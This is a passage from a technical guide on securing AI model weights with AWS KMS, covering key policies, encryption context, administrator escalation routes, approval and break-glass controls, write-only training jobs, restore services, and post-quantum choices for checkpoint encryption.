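        "kms:DescribeKey",
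        "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
        "kms:PutKeyPolicy",
        "kms:ListGrants",
        "kms:RevokeGrant",
        "kms:EnableKey",
        "kms:DisableKey"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "Writers",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {
        "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ckpt-writer"
      },
      "Action": "kms:GenerateDataKey",
      "Resource": "*",
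      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
        "kms:EncryptionContext:model": "heron-1t",
        "kms:EncryptionContext:run": "run-07"
      }}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "Readers",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {
        "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/eval-reader"
      },
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
        "kms:EncryptionContext:model": "heron-1t",
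        "kms:EncryptionContext:run": "run-07"
      }}
    }
  ]
}
```

"Version" is the version of AWS's policy language, not the date of the policy, and "Id" is an arbitrary label. Each statement has the same parts. "Sid" is its name, "Effect" sets whether it allows or denies, "Principal" is the identity it applies to, "Action" lists the operations, and the asterisk after "Resource" again means this key alone. "Condition" adds tests the request must pass.

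**The root user.** The first statement uses the condition that prevents delegation. AWS's version allows the root user every operation, but three are enough to repair the policy: DescribeKey, which shows the key's details, GetKeyPolicy, which reads the policy, and PutKeyPolicy, which replaces it. These are enough because whoever can replace the policy can add anything else that's missing.

**Administrators.** The key-admin role can read and replace the policy, list and revoke grants, and enable or disable the key, but it can't decrypt. The console's default policy is much broader. It uses wildcards such as kms:Create\*, which includes the right to create grants, and AWS notes that a wildcard also allows any matching operation it adds later. The default also lets administrators change the key's tags, which can change who has access at companies whose identity policies depend on tags. The example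 omits the wildcards and the rights to create grants, change tags, and delete the key.

**Writers.** The training job's role can ask for new data keys and do nothing else with the KMS key.

The evaluation job's role can decrypt data keys but can't create them. The console's standard statement for key users would give both roles Encrypt, Decrypt, GenerateDataKey and ReEncrypt. ReEncrypt never returns plaintext, but it can re-encrypt a data key under a different KMS key. A role that may re-encrypt from the checkpoint key to a key it chooses can then decrypt the result there, so the policy's author should treat that permission as equivalent to Decrypt.

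The console also adds a statement that lets key users create grants for AWS services that work on their behalf. An encrypted disk needs this statement, but client-side encryption doesn't, so the example omits it.

### What the encryption context adds

The condition on the last two statements tests the labels in the encryption context. When ckpt-writer requests a data key, it must send the labels model = heron-1t and run = run-07. If it leaves one out, the request fails, which also prevents workers from writing unlabelled shards.

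Now suppose the same KMS key also protects run-08, and eval-reader gets hold of a shard from that run. If the role sends the shard's true labels, the request fails because the policy doesn't let it decrypt anything labelled run-08. If it sends run-07 labels instead, the policy allows the request, but decryption fails because those labels don't match the ones bound to the data key.

AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* calls conditions like these the most effective way to narrow permission to use a key, because they tie the permission to specific ciphertext. They work only for operations whose requests include an encryption context. DescribeKey requests, for example, don't include one, so the operation will always fail if a policy author adds it to the Readers statement.

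The policy tests only the labels it mentions, so a writer can add others, such as a step number. The author can delete the "run" line from eval-reader's statement to let that role compare all runs of the model. The protection depends on writers labeling their shards correctly. A compromised worker that may write only as run-07 can't label its shards as another run's, but a role with no condition could give a shard any label.

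### One key per organisation, per model or per run

Since labels can separate runs under a single key, a developer could protect every checkpoint in the company with one KMS key. This arrangement is the simplest to set up, but mistakes in it are the most dangerous, because one reader statement without its condition would let that reader decrypt every model's checkpoints. Disabling the key during a theft would also stop every training job and inference server at once. AWS allows 32 KB for a key policy, and a pair of writer and reader statements like the ones above takes up about 700 characters, so the policy would be full after roughly 45 runs.

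With one key per run, a mistake exposes one run, and an administrator can shut off an abandoned run without affecting anything else. AWS charges about a dollar a month per key. A developer who starts ten runs a week would have 520 keys after a year and pay about $520 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of storing 20 petabytes. Keeping 520 policies correct is the bigger problem. A researcher who compares 30 runs needs an entry in 30 policies. The developer would have to generate the policies from a template, and a mistake in the template could then appear in all 520.

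One key per model seems the best default for models worth stealing, with labels to separate the runs. Teams usually need access by model anyway. Exported weights should have their own key, so that inference servers, which are numerous and exposed, can't decrypt the training checkpoints. Small experiments can share a key.

There is a stronger reason to use more keys on Google Cloud and Azure, because their access rules can't check labels of this kind. On either platform, a developer who wants to let a reader decrypt checkpoints from one run but not another has to encrypt the two runs with different keys.

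### How administrators can give themselves access

The example policy doesn't let key-admin decrypt, but it lets key-admin replace the policy. A person with that role can add themselves to the Readers statement, decrypt what they want and restore the old policy. AWS warns about this in its description of the default administrators.

The policy change can be brief. If the developer encrypted the 2 TB of exported weights under one data key, a single Decrypt call returns the key needed to decrypt them all. Restoring the policy a minute later doesn't stop someone who has already copied that data key from using it.

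A grant achieves the same thing without changing the key policy, so a reviewer who reads only the policy won't see it. According to AWS, someone whom a policy allows to create grants can grant any of the permitted operations, including ones they don't hold themselves, to an identity that may be in a different account or organisation. AWS compares the security implications of this right to those of being able to set the policy.

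Administrators can limit the right to create grants with AWS conditions that restrict who may receive a grant and which operations it may include, or that require an AWS service to make the request. These conditions are useful for a deployment program that admits inference servers, for instance. They don't restrict key-admin, which could remove them.

A key policy statement that denies Decrypt to everyone except eval-reader is a bit better. Denials override grants, so a grant wouldn't let anyone else decrypt. The administrator could still remove the denial, but only by changing the policy, which is easier to notice than a new grant.

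An explicit denial on the administrator's own role has a similar weakness. In AWS's guide to separating bucket and key administrators, the key administrator's identity policy allows all KMS operations but explicitly denies encryption, decryption and re-encryption. The administrator then can't decrypt under that role, even after editing the key policy, but can still edit the policy to give decryption access to a colleague or to a second role that the administrator can assume.

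To read a checkpoint, a key administrator also needs the encrypted file. If key administrators have no access to storage, and storage administrators can't change the key policy, an insider on either side needs help from the other. Most of the remedies below are meant to preserve this separation.

### Four remedies

The developer creates the KMS keys in a separate account that contains nothing else and leaves the training jobs and buckets where they are. Administrators of the training account can then give their roles identity policies that allow decryption, but these policies won't work until the key policy in the other account also grants the role access. Administrators of the key account can add themselves to the key policy, but their account holds no checkpoints to decrypt.

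AWS's example key policy for cross-account access grants access to the whole outside account and lets that account's administrators choose which roles may use the key. For checkpoints, this would recreate the delegation problem, because the storage team would again decide who can decrypt them. The policy should name individual roles instead. Even then, administrators of the training account control who can assume those roles, so keeping the key in a separate account protects mainly against new roles gaining decrypt access and much less against misuse of roles that already have it.

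**Denials from above.** A service control policy applies to an account from outside, and the account's own administrators can't remove it. In the key account, the developer can use one to reserve changes to key access for a single approved role:

```
{
  "Sid": "OnlyThePipelineChangesAccess",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["kms:PutKeyPolicy", "kms:CreateGrant"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals": {
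    "aws:PrincipalArn":
      "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/key-policy-pipeline"
  }}
}
```

With this in force, key-admin can no longer change the policy or create grants, whatever the key policy allows. Only the pipeline, an automated program, can. The denial also applies to the account's root user, so it disables the example policy's recovery route, which AWS recommends as a precaution for exceptional circumstances. Service control policies don't bind identities in the organisation's management account or in outside companies. To stop someone from giving an outside account access to the key, the developer needs a resource control policy that denies use of the key to any caller from outside the organisation.

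Developers who want two people to approve each key policy change have to build that step themselves. AWS has a feature called Multi-party approval, but *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only certain operations in AWS's backup and payment cryptography services, not key policy changes. Developers usually build the step around the pipeline. They keep the text of each key policy in a code repository and require two people to approve a change before the pipeline applies it. The repository should hold the complete, current text because PutKeyPolicy replaces the whole policy, so applying an old copy could restore a removed reader's access.

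The approvers' accounts can be a weak point. Until February 2026, an administrator of a company's login system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place in AWS's approval feature. AWS then began requiring a one-time password for votes. A home-made approval system has the same problem if one administrator can log in as both reviewers, and a similar one if a repository administrator can switch off the review requirement.

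*AWS KMS Key Policy Updated via PutKeyPolicy* (2026), a ready-made detection rule from the security company Elastic, raises an alert whenever someone successfully replaces a key policy. Elastic recommends comparing the old and new text, looking for unfamiliar accounts, and checking for a matching work ticket. It rates the alert as medium severity, which makes sense for ordinary keys but is too low for one that protects a frontier model.

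The rule also needs changes before it suits a checkpoint key. To avoid false alarms, it ignores requests whose software identifies itself as Terraform or Pulumi, two common deployment tools. The caller's software supplies that description, so it is poor evidence of who made the change. Exempting only the pipeline's role, and only when the new policy matches the approved text, would be safer. The rule also doesn't cover new grants or changes to a reader role's trust policy, which should have separate alerts.

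| Remedy | What it costs | Who could still open a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account for keys | Two changes in two accounts for each new reader | A key administrator together with a storage administrator, or one person with control of both accounts |
| Denials from above | Central staff must handle exceptions, and a badly written rule can block recovery | An administrator of the whole organisation, who can lift the denial and may be able to enter every account |
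| Approval by two people | Reviewers' time and a delay before each change | Two approvers together, or one person who controls both approvers' logins or the pipeline |
| Alerts | Staff on call and some false alarms | Anyone who finishes before the response arrives, or who has help from the staff on call |

A small developer can set up the separate account and the alerts in a few days, and these two measures probably give the most protection for the effort. For a frontier model, all four measures seem worthwhile. An administrator of the whole organisation remains a risk under every arrangement, so very few people should have that power, and none of them should use it for daily work.

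### Two-person approval at AI developers

Developers have described two-person approval for access to model weights since at least 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Staff would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even small laboratories had the resources to do this.

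OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described AccessManager, a service OpenAI used internally to send each access request to the approvers that a policy specified. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person, and permission expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to staff who requested access, and people checked the suggestions. Changes to infrastructure code also required multi-party approval.

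These approvals concerned storage. The post mentions key management services as a place to keep credentials and other secrets, but doesn't describe who could change the policies of keys that protect weights. If one administrator can change a key's policy alone, that person can decide who uses the key, even if the bucket requires two approvals.

Later descriptions are similar. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that employees who needed access to weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expired automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with newer laws in California and the EU, lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026, OpenAI added in *Pacing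 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had been reducing standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time) in its research environment.

All of this information comes from the companies themselves, and none of them has published how often approvers refuse requests or how often staff bypass the system. Anthropic said the main benefit was a lower chance that one compromised account would expose the weights. Its security standard at the time did not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for those people, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would stop them.

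Approving each read also works only for people. An evaluation job may decrypt hundreds of data keys overnight, and no one will approve each call. For machine identities, the two people have to approve the change that lets the role decrypt. These changes are rare enough for a reviewer to read each one properly, at least if the developer hasn't created a separate key for every small experiment.

### Emergency access

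Any of these controls can fail at a bad time. The pipeline may be down, both approvers may be asleep, or someone may have deleted a role that the policy names. Developers therefore keep "break-glass" access, an emergency-only way around the normal process. Elastic recommends that only break-glass roles hold the right to replace a key policy. If a pipeline makes the routine changes, no person needs that right outside an emergency.

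Two kinds of emergency need different controls. If a thief is downloading checkpoints, someone has to disable the key quickly. Disabling a key reveals nothing, so one person on call should be able to do it alone, and the example gives key-admin that right. However, a mistaken or malicious shutdown stops training and serving until someone enables the key again. If staff have lost access to a key, they need to change its policy, which could expose the weights, so two people should have to take part. A delay of a few hours is usually acceptable in that case.

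One way to enforce this is to split the login. One group holds the password for the emergency role, and another holds the hardware security key in a safe that the first group can't open. The role should have permission to repair the policy but not to decrypt. Its holders could still give themselves permission to decrypt, but they would have to make a visible change to do so. The developer also has to exempt the role from the organisation-wide denial in advance, or be able to reach someone who can lift that denial.

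Staff who hold emergency access are attractive targets for bribery, coercion and hacking, particularly if the same login works for every key. If a company has 520 carefully separated keys but one emergency role that can rewrite all of their policies, an intruder would target that role instead of the keys. A frontier model's key should therefore have its own emergency role, with different holders from the one for routine keys. Whoever controls the email address and second login factor of the key account's root user may be able to take over the account, so the two should belong to different people.

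Any use of emergency access should alert people outside the group that holds it. After the emergency, the holders should replace the password, and someone from outside the group should compare the key policy with the approved text and list the grants, since a grant made during the emergency would remain in force after the policy is repaired. The holders should also practise the whole procedure on a test key once or twice a year. Otherwise, they may find out during a real lockout that the hardware key is missing or that a newer deny statement blocks the role.

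## Letting training jobs write checkpoints they cannot read back

The example policy lets the training job store encrypted checkpoints but not decrypt stored ones. This doesn't protect the current model from an intruder who controls the training machines, because the job holds the current weights in memory. Each worker in the running example keeps only its own 3.4 GB of the training state, but many training programs pass every layer's weights between workers at each step. A patient intruder on one worker may therefore be able to collect much more than that worker's share.

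Making the role write-only limits the damage from stolen credentials. All 4,096 workers carry credentials for ckpt-writer, so those credentials are among the easiest in the company to steal. If the role could decrypt, someone who found them in a log file could download and read old checkpoints from any machine. With a write-only role, the same person gets only ciphertext. An intruder who controls a worker can still read what passes through its memory, but can't use its credentials to decrypt checkpoints from other runs, which may include finished models. Protecting earlier checkpoints from the same run matters less, since most are weaker versions of the model the intruder can already see.

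### Why S3 asks writers for the right to decrypt

When Amazon S3 does the encryption itself, a training job may need permission to decrypt the checkpoints it writes. A program can send a file to S3 in one request or use a multipart upload, which sends the parts separately, often in parallel, and has S3 join them. According to AWS's *CreateMultipartUpload*, a multipart upload encrypted with a KMS key requires both kms:GenerateDataKey and kms:Decrypt. S3 encrypts each part as it arrives and has to decrypt the parts to assemble the object. It makes the KMS calls on behalf of the requester, so the training job needs the Decrypt permission even if it never reads a checkpoint.

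Developers can easily miss this problem until late. AWS's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that the AWS command-line tool, AWS programming libraries and many other programs automatically switch to multipart uploads for large files. The command-line tool switches at 8 MB by default, so a small test file uploads successfully but the first real shard fails with an "Access Denied" error. One customer who commented on the article was puzzled by this.

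AWS advises customers who see the error to add both permissions. That's reasonable for most data, but an engineer who does this to restart a stalled training run also lets 4,096 machines decrypt the checkpoints.

### Write-only with server-side encryption

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to upload each shard in a single request, which needs only kms:GenerateDataKey. AWS's *Uploading objects* lists a limit of 5 GB per request, so both the 3.4 GB shards and the 4 GB files of exported weights fit. This limit is separate from the maximum size of a stored object, which AWS raised from 5 TB to 50 TB in December 2025 (*Amazon S3 increases the maximum object size to 50 TB*, 2025). Objects over 5 GB still have to be uploaded in parts.

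With 4,096 workers, a job can save a checkpoint of up to 20.5 TB using single uploads, or about 1.46 trillion parameters at 14 bytes each. If the developer trained the example model on 2,048 workers instead, each shard would be 6.8 GB and the job would have to split each shard into two files.

The developer has to set the upload tool's multipart threshold above the size of the largest shard. If someone forgets, the upload fails visibly because the role can't decrypt, so a test with a full-size shard before the run starts will catch the mistake. Single uploads are somewhat slower, since each uses one connection and has to restart from the beginning if it breaks. At 90 MB/s, a 3.4 GB shard takes about 38 seconds, which hardly matters for an hourly save. A job that needs more speed can split each shard into four 850 MB files and upload them in parallel as separate objects.

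A developer who can't avoid multipart uploads can allow Decrypt only through S3, and withhold the right to fetch objects. The statement for the writer would look like this:

```
{
  "Sid": "WriterUploadsPartsThroughS3",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/ckpt-writer"
  },
  "Action": ["kms:GenerateDataKey", "kms:Decrypt"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
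    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:ViaService": "s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com"
    },
    "StringLike": {
      "kms:EncryptionContext:aws:s3:arn":
        "arn:aws:s3:::heron-ckpt/run-07/*"
    }
  }
}
```

The first condition blocks direct calls to KMS. The second uses the object's name, which S3 puts into the encryption context, to limit the role to files under run-07. The bucket policy should also explicitly deny ckpt-writer s3:GetObject and s3:GetObjectVersion, so that a broad role policy can't grant them.

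S3 Bucket Keys would break the second condition. An answer on re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, shows a policy rewritten to name the bucket instead of the object. The rewritten policy can limit a role to one bucket but not to one run within it.

This arrangement is weaker than using single uploads because the key policy now lets the writer decrypt, and only the bucket's rules keep it from reading checkpoints. A storage administrator could let ckpt-writer read all of run-07 by removing the denial and allowing downloads, without involving the people who manage the key.

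### Write-only with client-side encryption

Client-side encryption avoids the conflict because S3 receives ciphertext and doesn't need the developer's KMS key to join the parts. S3 still adds its own default encryption, but the job needs no KMS permission for that. The shards can be any size, and the Writers statement in the example policy works without changes.

According to AWS's *generate-data-key*, each GenerateDataKey request returns a unique data key. An intruder with the role's credentials can keep requesting new keys, but none of them will decrypt an existing shard. On Google Cloud and Azure, the writer generates the data key itself and needs permission only to wrap it.

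The writer has each data key in plaintext, so an intruder who is on a worker when it saves can copy the key and use it later to decrypt the stored shard. This is another reason to use a separate data key for each shard, since the intruder then gains only the 3.4 GB that the worker already had in memory.

Erasing the key from memory also takes care, because most training code is in Python, which may leave copies of a value behind after the program has finished with it. A small separate process in a lower-level language can do the encryption, overwrite the key and exit. The developer should also disable swap files and crash dumps on the workers, and turn off any option in the encryption library that keeps data keys for reuse.

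A write-only job can't check a save by reading it back, but it can send a checksum of the encrypted file with the upload. AWS states that S3 compares this with its own calculation and returns an error if they differ. The checksum catches damage in transit, but not errors the job made earlier, such as encrypting the shard wrongly, or storing the wrong data key beside it. A separate identity should restore a checkpoint from time to time to catch those errors, starting within the first hours of the run.

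### Writers that hold only a public key

So far the training job has had to call the KMS, or have S3 call it, for every shard. Public-key encryption removes the need for those calls when writing checkpoints. It uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. The developer creates an asymmetric KMS key, whose private key stays inside the KMS, and puts the public key in the training job's configuration. Each worker generates its own random data key, encrypts its shard, wraps the data key with the public key and erases the plaintext data key. To read the shard, a program sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which checks the program's permission and decrypts the data key with the private key.

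The training job then needs no KMS permission, and an outage at the KMS doesn't interrupt saving. This is particularly useful on a cluster rented from another provider, where the developer may not want to put KMS credentials. S3 accepts only symmetric KMS keys for server-side encryption, so the workers have to encrypt the shards themselves.

Asymmetric KMS keys have some disadvantages. AWS doesn't allow an encryption context with them, so the key policy can no longer separate runs by label and the developer needs one key per run. The KMS log also has no entries for writes.

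AWS has another operation, GenerateDataKeyPairWithoutPlaintext, that brings the labels back. It returns a public key in plaintext and, as AWS describes, a copy of the private key in encrypted form. The operation has its own permission in AWS, which an administrator can grant without allowing Decrypt. A small setup service could use it as follows:

1. Before each save, the service requests a new key pair under the checkpoint KMS key, with the model, run and step as labels.
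2. It sends the public key to the 4,096 workers and stores the encrypted private key with the checkpoint.
3. Each worker wraps its own data key with the public key.
4. A reader later asks the KMS to decrypt the private key, repeating the labels, and uses it to unwrap the 4,096 data keys on its own machine.

Neither the workers nor the setup service ever holds the private key in plaintext. A reader makes one KMS call per checkpoint instead of 4,096, but it receives a private key that it could keep. If the developer used one key pair for the whole run, a reader admitted on the first day could decrypt every later checkpoint without calling the KMS again. Using a new pair for every save means a kept key can decrypt only one checkpoint, and it requires only 1,440 pairs over the 60 days.

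All public-key designs depend on the workers having the right public key. An intruder who can edit the job's configuration could replace that key with their own and then decrypt any new checkpoint they copy, without compromising a worker. The developer would discover the swap only when a restore failed. The public key should therefore be part of the reviewed and signed job image rather than a setting that many people can change.

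### The December 2026 warning about deployed cryptography

Choosing a public-key method became harder in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software update to an existing method would not remove them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

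The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 and to finish critical systems earlier.

NIST's post-quantum standards replace public-key encryption and digital signatures, not symmetric ciphers such as AES, so the advice to migrate suggests that the problem lies in older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. This is an inference, and nothing in the statement shows whether either is affected, or at what key sizes. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect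 sensitive information.

A weakness that nobody can exploit today still matters for stored files. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. Someone could collect encrypted checkpoints too. The wrapped data key usually sits beside the shard, so a thief who copies both can decrypt the shard once the public-key method is broken, and no change to the key policy can prevent it. A frontier model loses much of its commercial value within a few years, which limits the risk, but the developer can't know how soon the method will be broken.

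Designs based on GenerateDataKey are much less exposed because AWS wraps those data keys with AES-256. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, found with AI, on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher, but the attack affects no production system.

The KMS returns each plaintext data key over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TLS has traditionally used elliptic curves to agree on session keys, so an eavesdropper who recorded those connections might one day recover the data keys with a quantum computer. AWS KMS supports a post-quantum option for TLS, and developers should make sure their programs use it.

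ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on a secret key, is the sensible choice for a new public-key writer. Unlike RSA, which encrypts a secret the worker chooses, ML-KEM produces a random 32-byte secret and a ciphertext from which the private key can recover it. The worker uses the secret to wrap its data key. At the middle security level, each ciphertext is 1,088 bytes, which adds up to about 4.5 MB for a 14 TB checkpoint. A cautious developer can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both.

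Support in key management services is recent:

- **AWS.** A copy of AWS's programming reference from July 2026, hosted by the database company Materialize, mentions ML-KEM for data key pairs outside China. AWS's *generate_data_key_pair* didn't mention it in March, so the option appears to be new. The uses that AWS listed for KMS keys themselves in July were encryption, signing, message authentication and key agreement, with no entry for methods like ML-KEM. On AWS, a post-quantum writer would therefore use the data key pairs described above, and readers would receive the private key.
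- **Google Cloud.** Its KMS introduced ML-KEM keys as a preview in late 2025, along with a hybrid called X-Wing that adds an elliptic-curve method. The private key stays inside the KMS.
- **Azure.** Key Vault has traditionally wrapped data keys with RSA. A developer should confirm that a post-quantum alternative is available before building a public-key writer there.

Most developers on AWS have little reason to take on the complications of public-key encryption. Client-side encryption with GenerateDataKey already lets a job write checkpoints it can't read back, and it wraps the data keys symmetrically. Public-key encryption makes the most sense when the training cluster can't or shouldn't reach the KMS at all.

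### Restarting a job that cannot read

A training job that crashes has to load its last checkpoint, which it can't do with write-only access. Large runs restart too often for a person to approve each restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Those figures date from 2024, so they are only a rough guide to current hardware. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 4,096 would have about two a day, or 130 over 60 days. Recovering from copies in neighbouring machines' memory would reduce the number of restarts that need remote storage.

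Granting the job a permanent right to decrypt for these occasions would be excessive. If each restart needs 15 minutes of access, 130 restarts add up to about 33 hours, or 2.3 percent of the run. The developer can instead create a restore identity, a separate machine identity that may decrypt one run's latest checkpoint for a short time. The workers never hold its credentials. A small restore service outside the training cluster uses it like this:

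1. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, reports that run-07 has failed and needs to restart.
2. The restore service looks up the last complete checkpoint in its own records, say step 18200, and verifies that nobody has altered it.
3. The service assumes the restore role with a session policy, an extra limit that applies only to those temporary credentials. The policy allows Decrypt only when the labels are run-07 and step 18200.
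4. It decrypts the 4,096 data keys and sends each worker the key to its own shard.
5. The workers fetch and decrypt their shards, erase the keys and continue as write-only writers. The credentials expire after 15 minutes, the shortest time AWS allows for an assumed role.

The KMS can match the labels but cannot determine which checkpoint is the latest, so the restore service must record that itself. The training job must also include the step number in the encryption context when it saves a checkpoint, or the session policy has nothing to match.

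Client-side encryption leaves only ciphertext in storage, so downloading the shards is not dangerous here. The restore service needs the encrypted data keys but no permission to download shards. To read a whole checkpoint, an intruder would have to compromise both the restore service and an identity that can download the shards, or take over all the workers.

With server-side encryption on S3, the workers have to assume the restore role themselves, because AWS checks whether the identity requesting a file may decrypt it. One compromised worker could then download the whole latest checkpoint during those 15 minutes. That's still far better than giving workers standing permission to decrypt every checkpoint of the run.

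An intruder might crash the job on purpose to trigger a restore. With the first design, they would gain almost nothing, because each worker gets back only the state it held before the crash. Researchers sometimes want to return to an older checkpoint, for instance after training becomes unstable. The restore service should require a person to approve those requests, which are much less frequent than crashes.

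The restore service adds a point of failure. At $2 per GPU-hour, every hour that 4,096 GPUs wait for it costs about $8,200. The service therefore needs a standby copy in another location.

### A separate key for each restart

*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement in hardware, which adds encryption engines and a security chip to a Graphcore AI processor. The training program runs inside the processor, and the host computer that feeds it data has access only to ciphertext, including the encrypted checkpoints.

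The design has a separate checkpoint key for each "epoch". The epoch counter goes up each time the job resumes from a checkpoint, not after each pass through the training data, as is usual in machine learning. On a restart, the security chip installs the previous epoch's key to load the old checkpoint and a new key to save later ones. A run with 130 restarts would have 131 epochs, so in the running example a leaked key would expose about 11 hourly checkpoints instead of all 1,440.

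No single party has to store these keys. Several organisations may contribute data or code to one training job, and each party p supplies a secret random value s for every run. The security chip combines the values with a key derivation function (KDF), which turns secret inputs into a key:

k_save = KDF(all parties' values for the current run, "ck")

k_load = KDF(all parties' values for the previous run, "ck")

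Before the job can resume, every party must resend its old value and send a new one. Each party first checks a signed hardware report (attestation) that identifies the program, the epoch and the checkpoint from which the job will continue. Any party can therefore refuse a restart. The new key stays secret as long as at least one party's value does.

The processor also binds the epoch, the checkpoint number and the position of each piece of data into the encryption. Loading fails if the host alters the checkpoint the parties approved or supplies a different one.

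Vaswani and colleagues had not yet implemented secure resumption, the part of their design that matters most here, and their prototype software supported only one processor. They also did not guarantee that a job resumes from the latest checkpoint, which would require trusted storage. In tests on small image classifiers, the protections added 3 percent to training time for the largest model and up to 58 percent for the smallest, mainly because of setup work in the prototype's firmware.

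A developer can copy the basic idea without special hardware by requesting one data key pair per restart. That gives weaker protection than a new pair for every save, but it requires only 131 pairs, and the setup service can stay offline between restarts.

### When a writer overwrites or corrupts checkpoints

A role that can't read checkpoints can still destroy or replace them. An intruder with ckpt-writer's credentials could upload random bytes under the name of each existing shard and demand a ransom. They could also upload altered weights, such as ones with a hidden backdoor, and the job would load them at its next restart. The authentication tag in AES-GCM doesn't prevent this, because a role that can request data keys can produce a valid tag for a false shard. With a public-key writer, anyone who has the public key and permission to upload can do the same.

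With S3 versioning on, an upload under an existing name creates a new version and keeps the old one. The writer must not have permission to delete versions or change the bucket's settings. Versioning makes recovery possible, but a program that requests the file by name alone gets the newest version, which may be a false checkpoint. The restore service should record each shard's version identifier and have the workers request exactly that version.

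S3 also offers conditional writes, which reject an upload if an object with that name already exists. The uploading program has to request this check, so an intruder could leave it out unless a bucket policy requires it.

**Write-once storage.** An intruder with an identity that can delete versions can defeat versioning. S3 Object Lock prevents anyone from deleting or replacing a stored version before a set date. In its strict "compliance" mode, even the account's root user can't do so. The developer pays for every locked file until the date passes, so locking all 20 petabytes for months would cost roughly $400,000 a month if storage costs two cents per gigabyte. Locking each hourly checkpoint for two days takes about 670 TB at any one time, and keeping one checkpoint a day for the whole run adds up to 840 TB.

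AWS shows that an upload request can include its own lock settings. An intruder could use them to lock worthless files for years at the developer's expense. It's safer to set a default lock period on the bucket and deny the writer permission to choose a different one.

A digital signature lets the restore service detect a replaced shard. After each save, a coordinating program lists the 4,096 shards with a hash of each (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). It adds the model, run and step, then signs the list with a key in the KMS. The hashes take up about 131 KB, at 32 bytes each. The workers don't have permission to sign, so an intruder with their credentials can upload a false shard but can't sign a list that matches it. The restore service verifies the signature before it decrypts any data keys.

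The coordinator should collect the hashes directly from the workers rather than compute them from storage, where an intruder may already have replaced a file. It should also run under its own identity on a separate machine. AWS KMS supports ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum signature standard, for the signing key. Post-quantum signatures are less urgent than post-quantum encryption, because a future attacker gains little from forging the signature on a run that has already finished.

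An old checkpoint keeps its valid signature, so an intruder could offer last week's checkpoint as the latest and waste a week of training. The restore service's record of the latest step prevents this if the writer can't edit the record. Signatures also can't detect a worker that corrupts the weights in memory before saving, since the hash it reports will match the corrupted shard.

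## Granting decryption to inference servers and other readers

A training job doesn't need permission to decrypt stored checkpoints because the restore identity handles its restarts, but an inference server does because it has to compute with the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, notes that methods for computing on data without decrypting it are not yet fast enough for AI inference. The developer therefore has to let some programs decrypt checkpoints, and can only limit which programs do so and how much each can decrypt.

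### Who needs plaintext weights

Some programs need a model's answers but not its weights. Most evaluation jobs, for example, send the model questions and score the replies. If one evaluation server loads a checkpoint and 40 test programs query it over the network, only the server needs permission to decrypt. Researchers can then rewrite the test programs every day without changing the key policy.

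The remaining readers differ mainly in what they open and for how long:

| Reader | What it opens | How long it needs the key | Narrowest practical right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference servers | One release of the exported weights | A few minutes at each start | Decrypt with the export key, from the serving network only |
| Evaluation server | Selected training checkpoints | Minutes per checkpoint | A grant for one checkpoint, retired after loading |
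| Fine-tuning jobs | The exported weights | Minutes at the start | A grant for one release, with write-only access to a different key for the results |
| Researchers who study the weights directly | One checkpoint or release | Hours or days | A temporary grant that two people approve |

These readers need the key only briefly. An inference server that restarts once a week and takes ten minutes to load its weights needs permission to decrypt 0.1 percent of the time.

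### Limiting one reader

With client-side encryption, the policy of the exported weights' own KMS key might admit the inference servers like this:

```
{
  "Sid": "ServersOpenOneRelease",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/heron-server"
  },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
    "kms:EncryptionContext:model": "heron-1t",
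    "kms:EncryptionContext:release": "2026-11",
    "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
  }}
}
```

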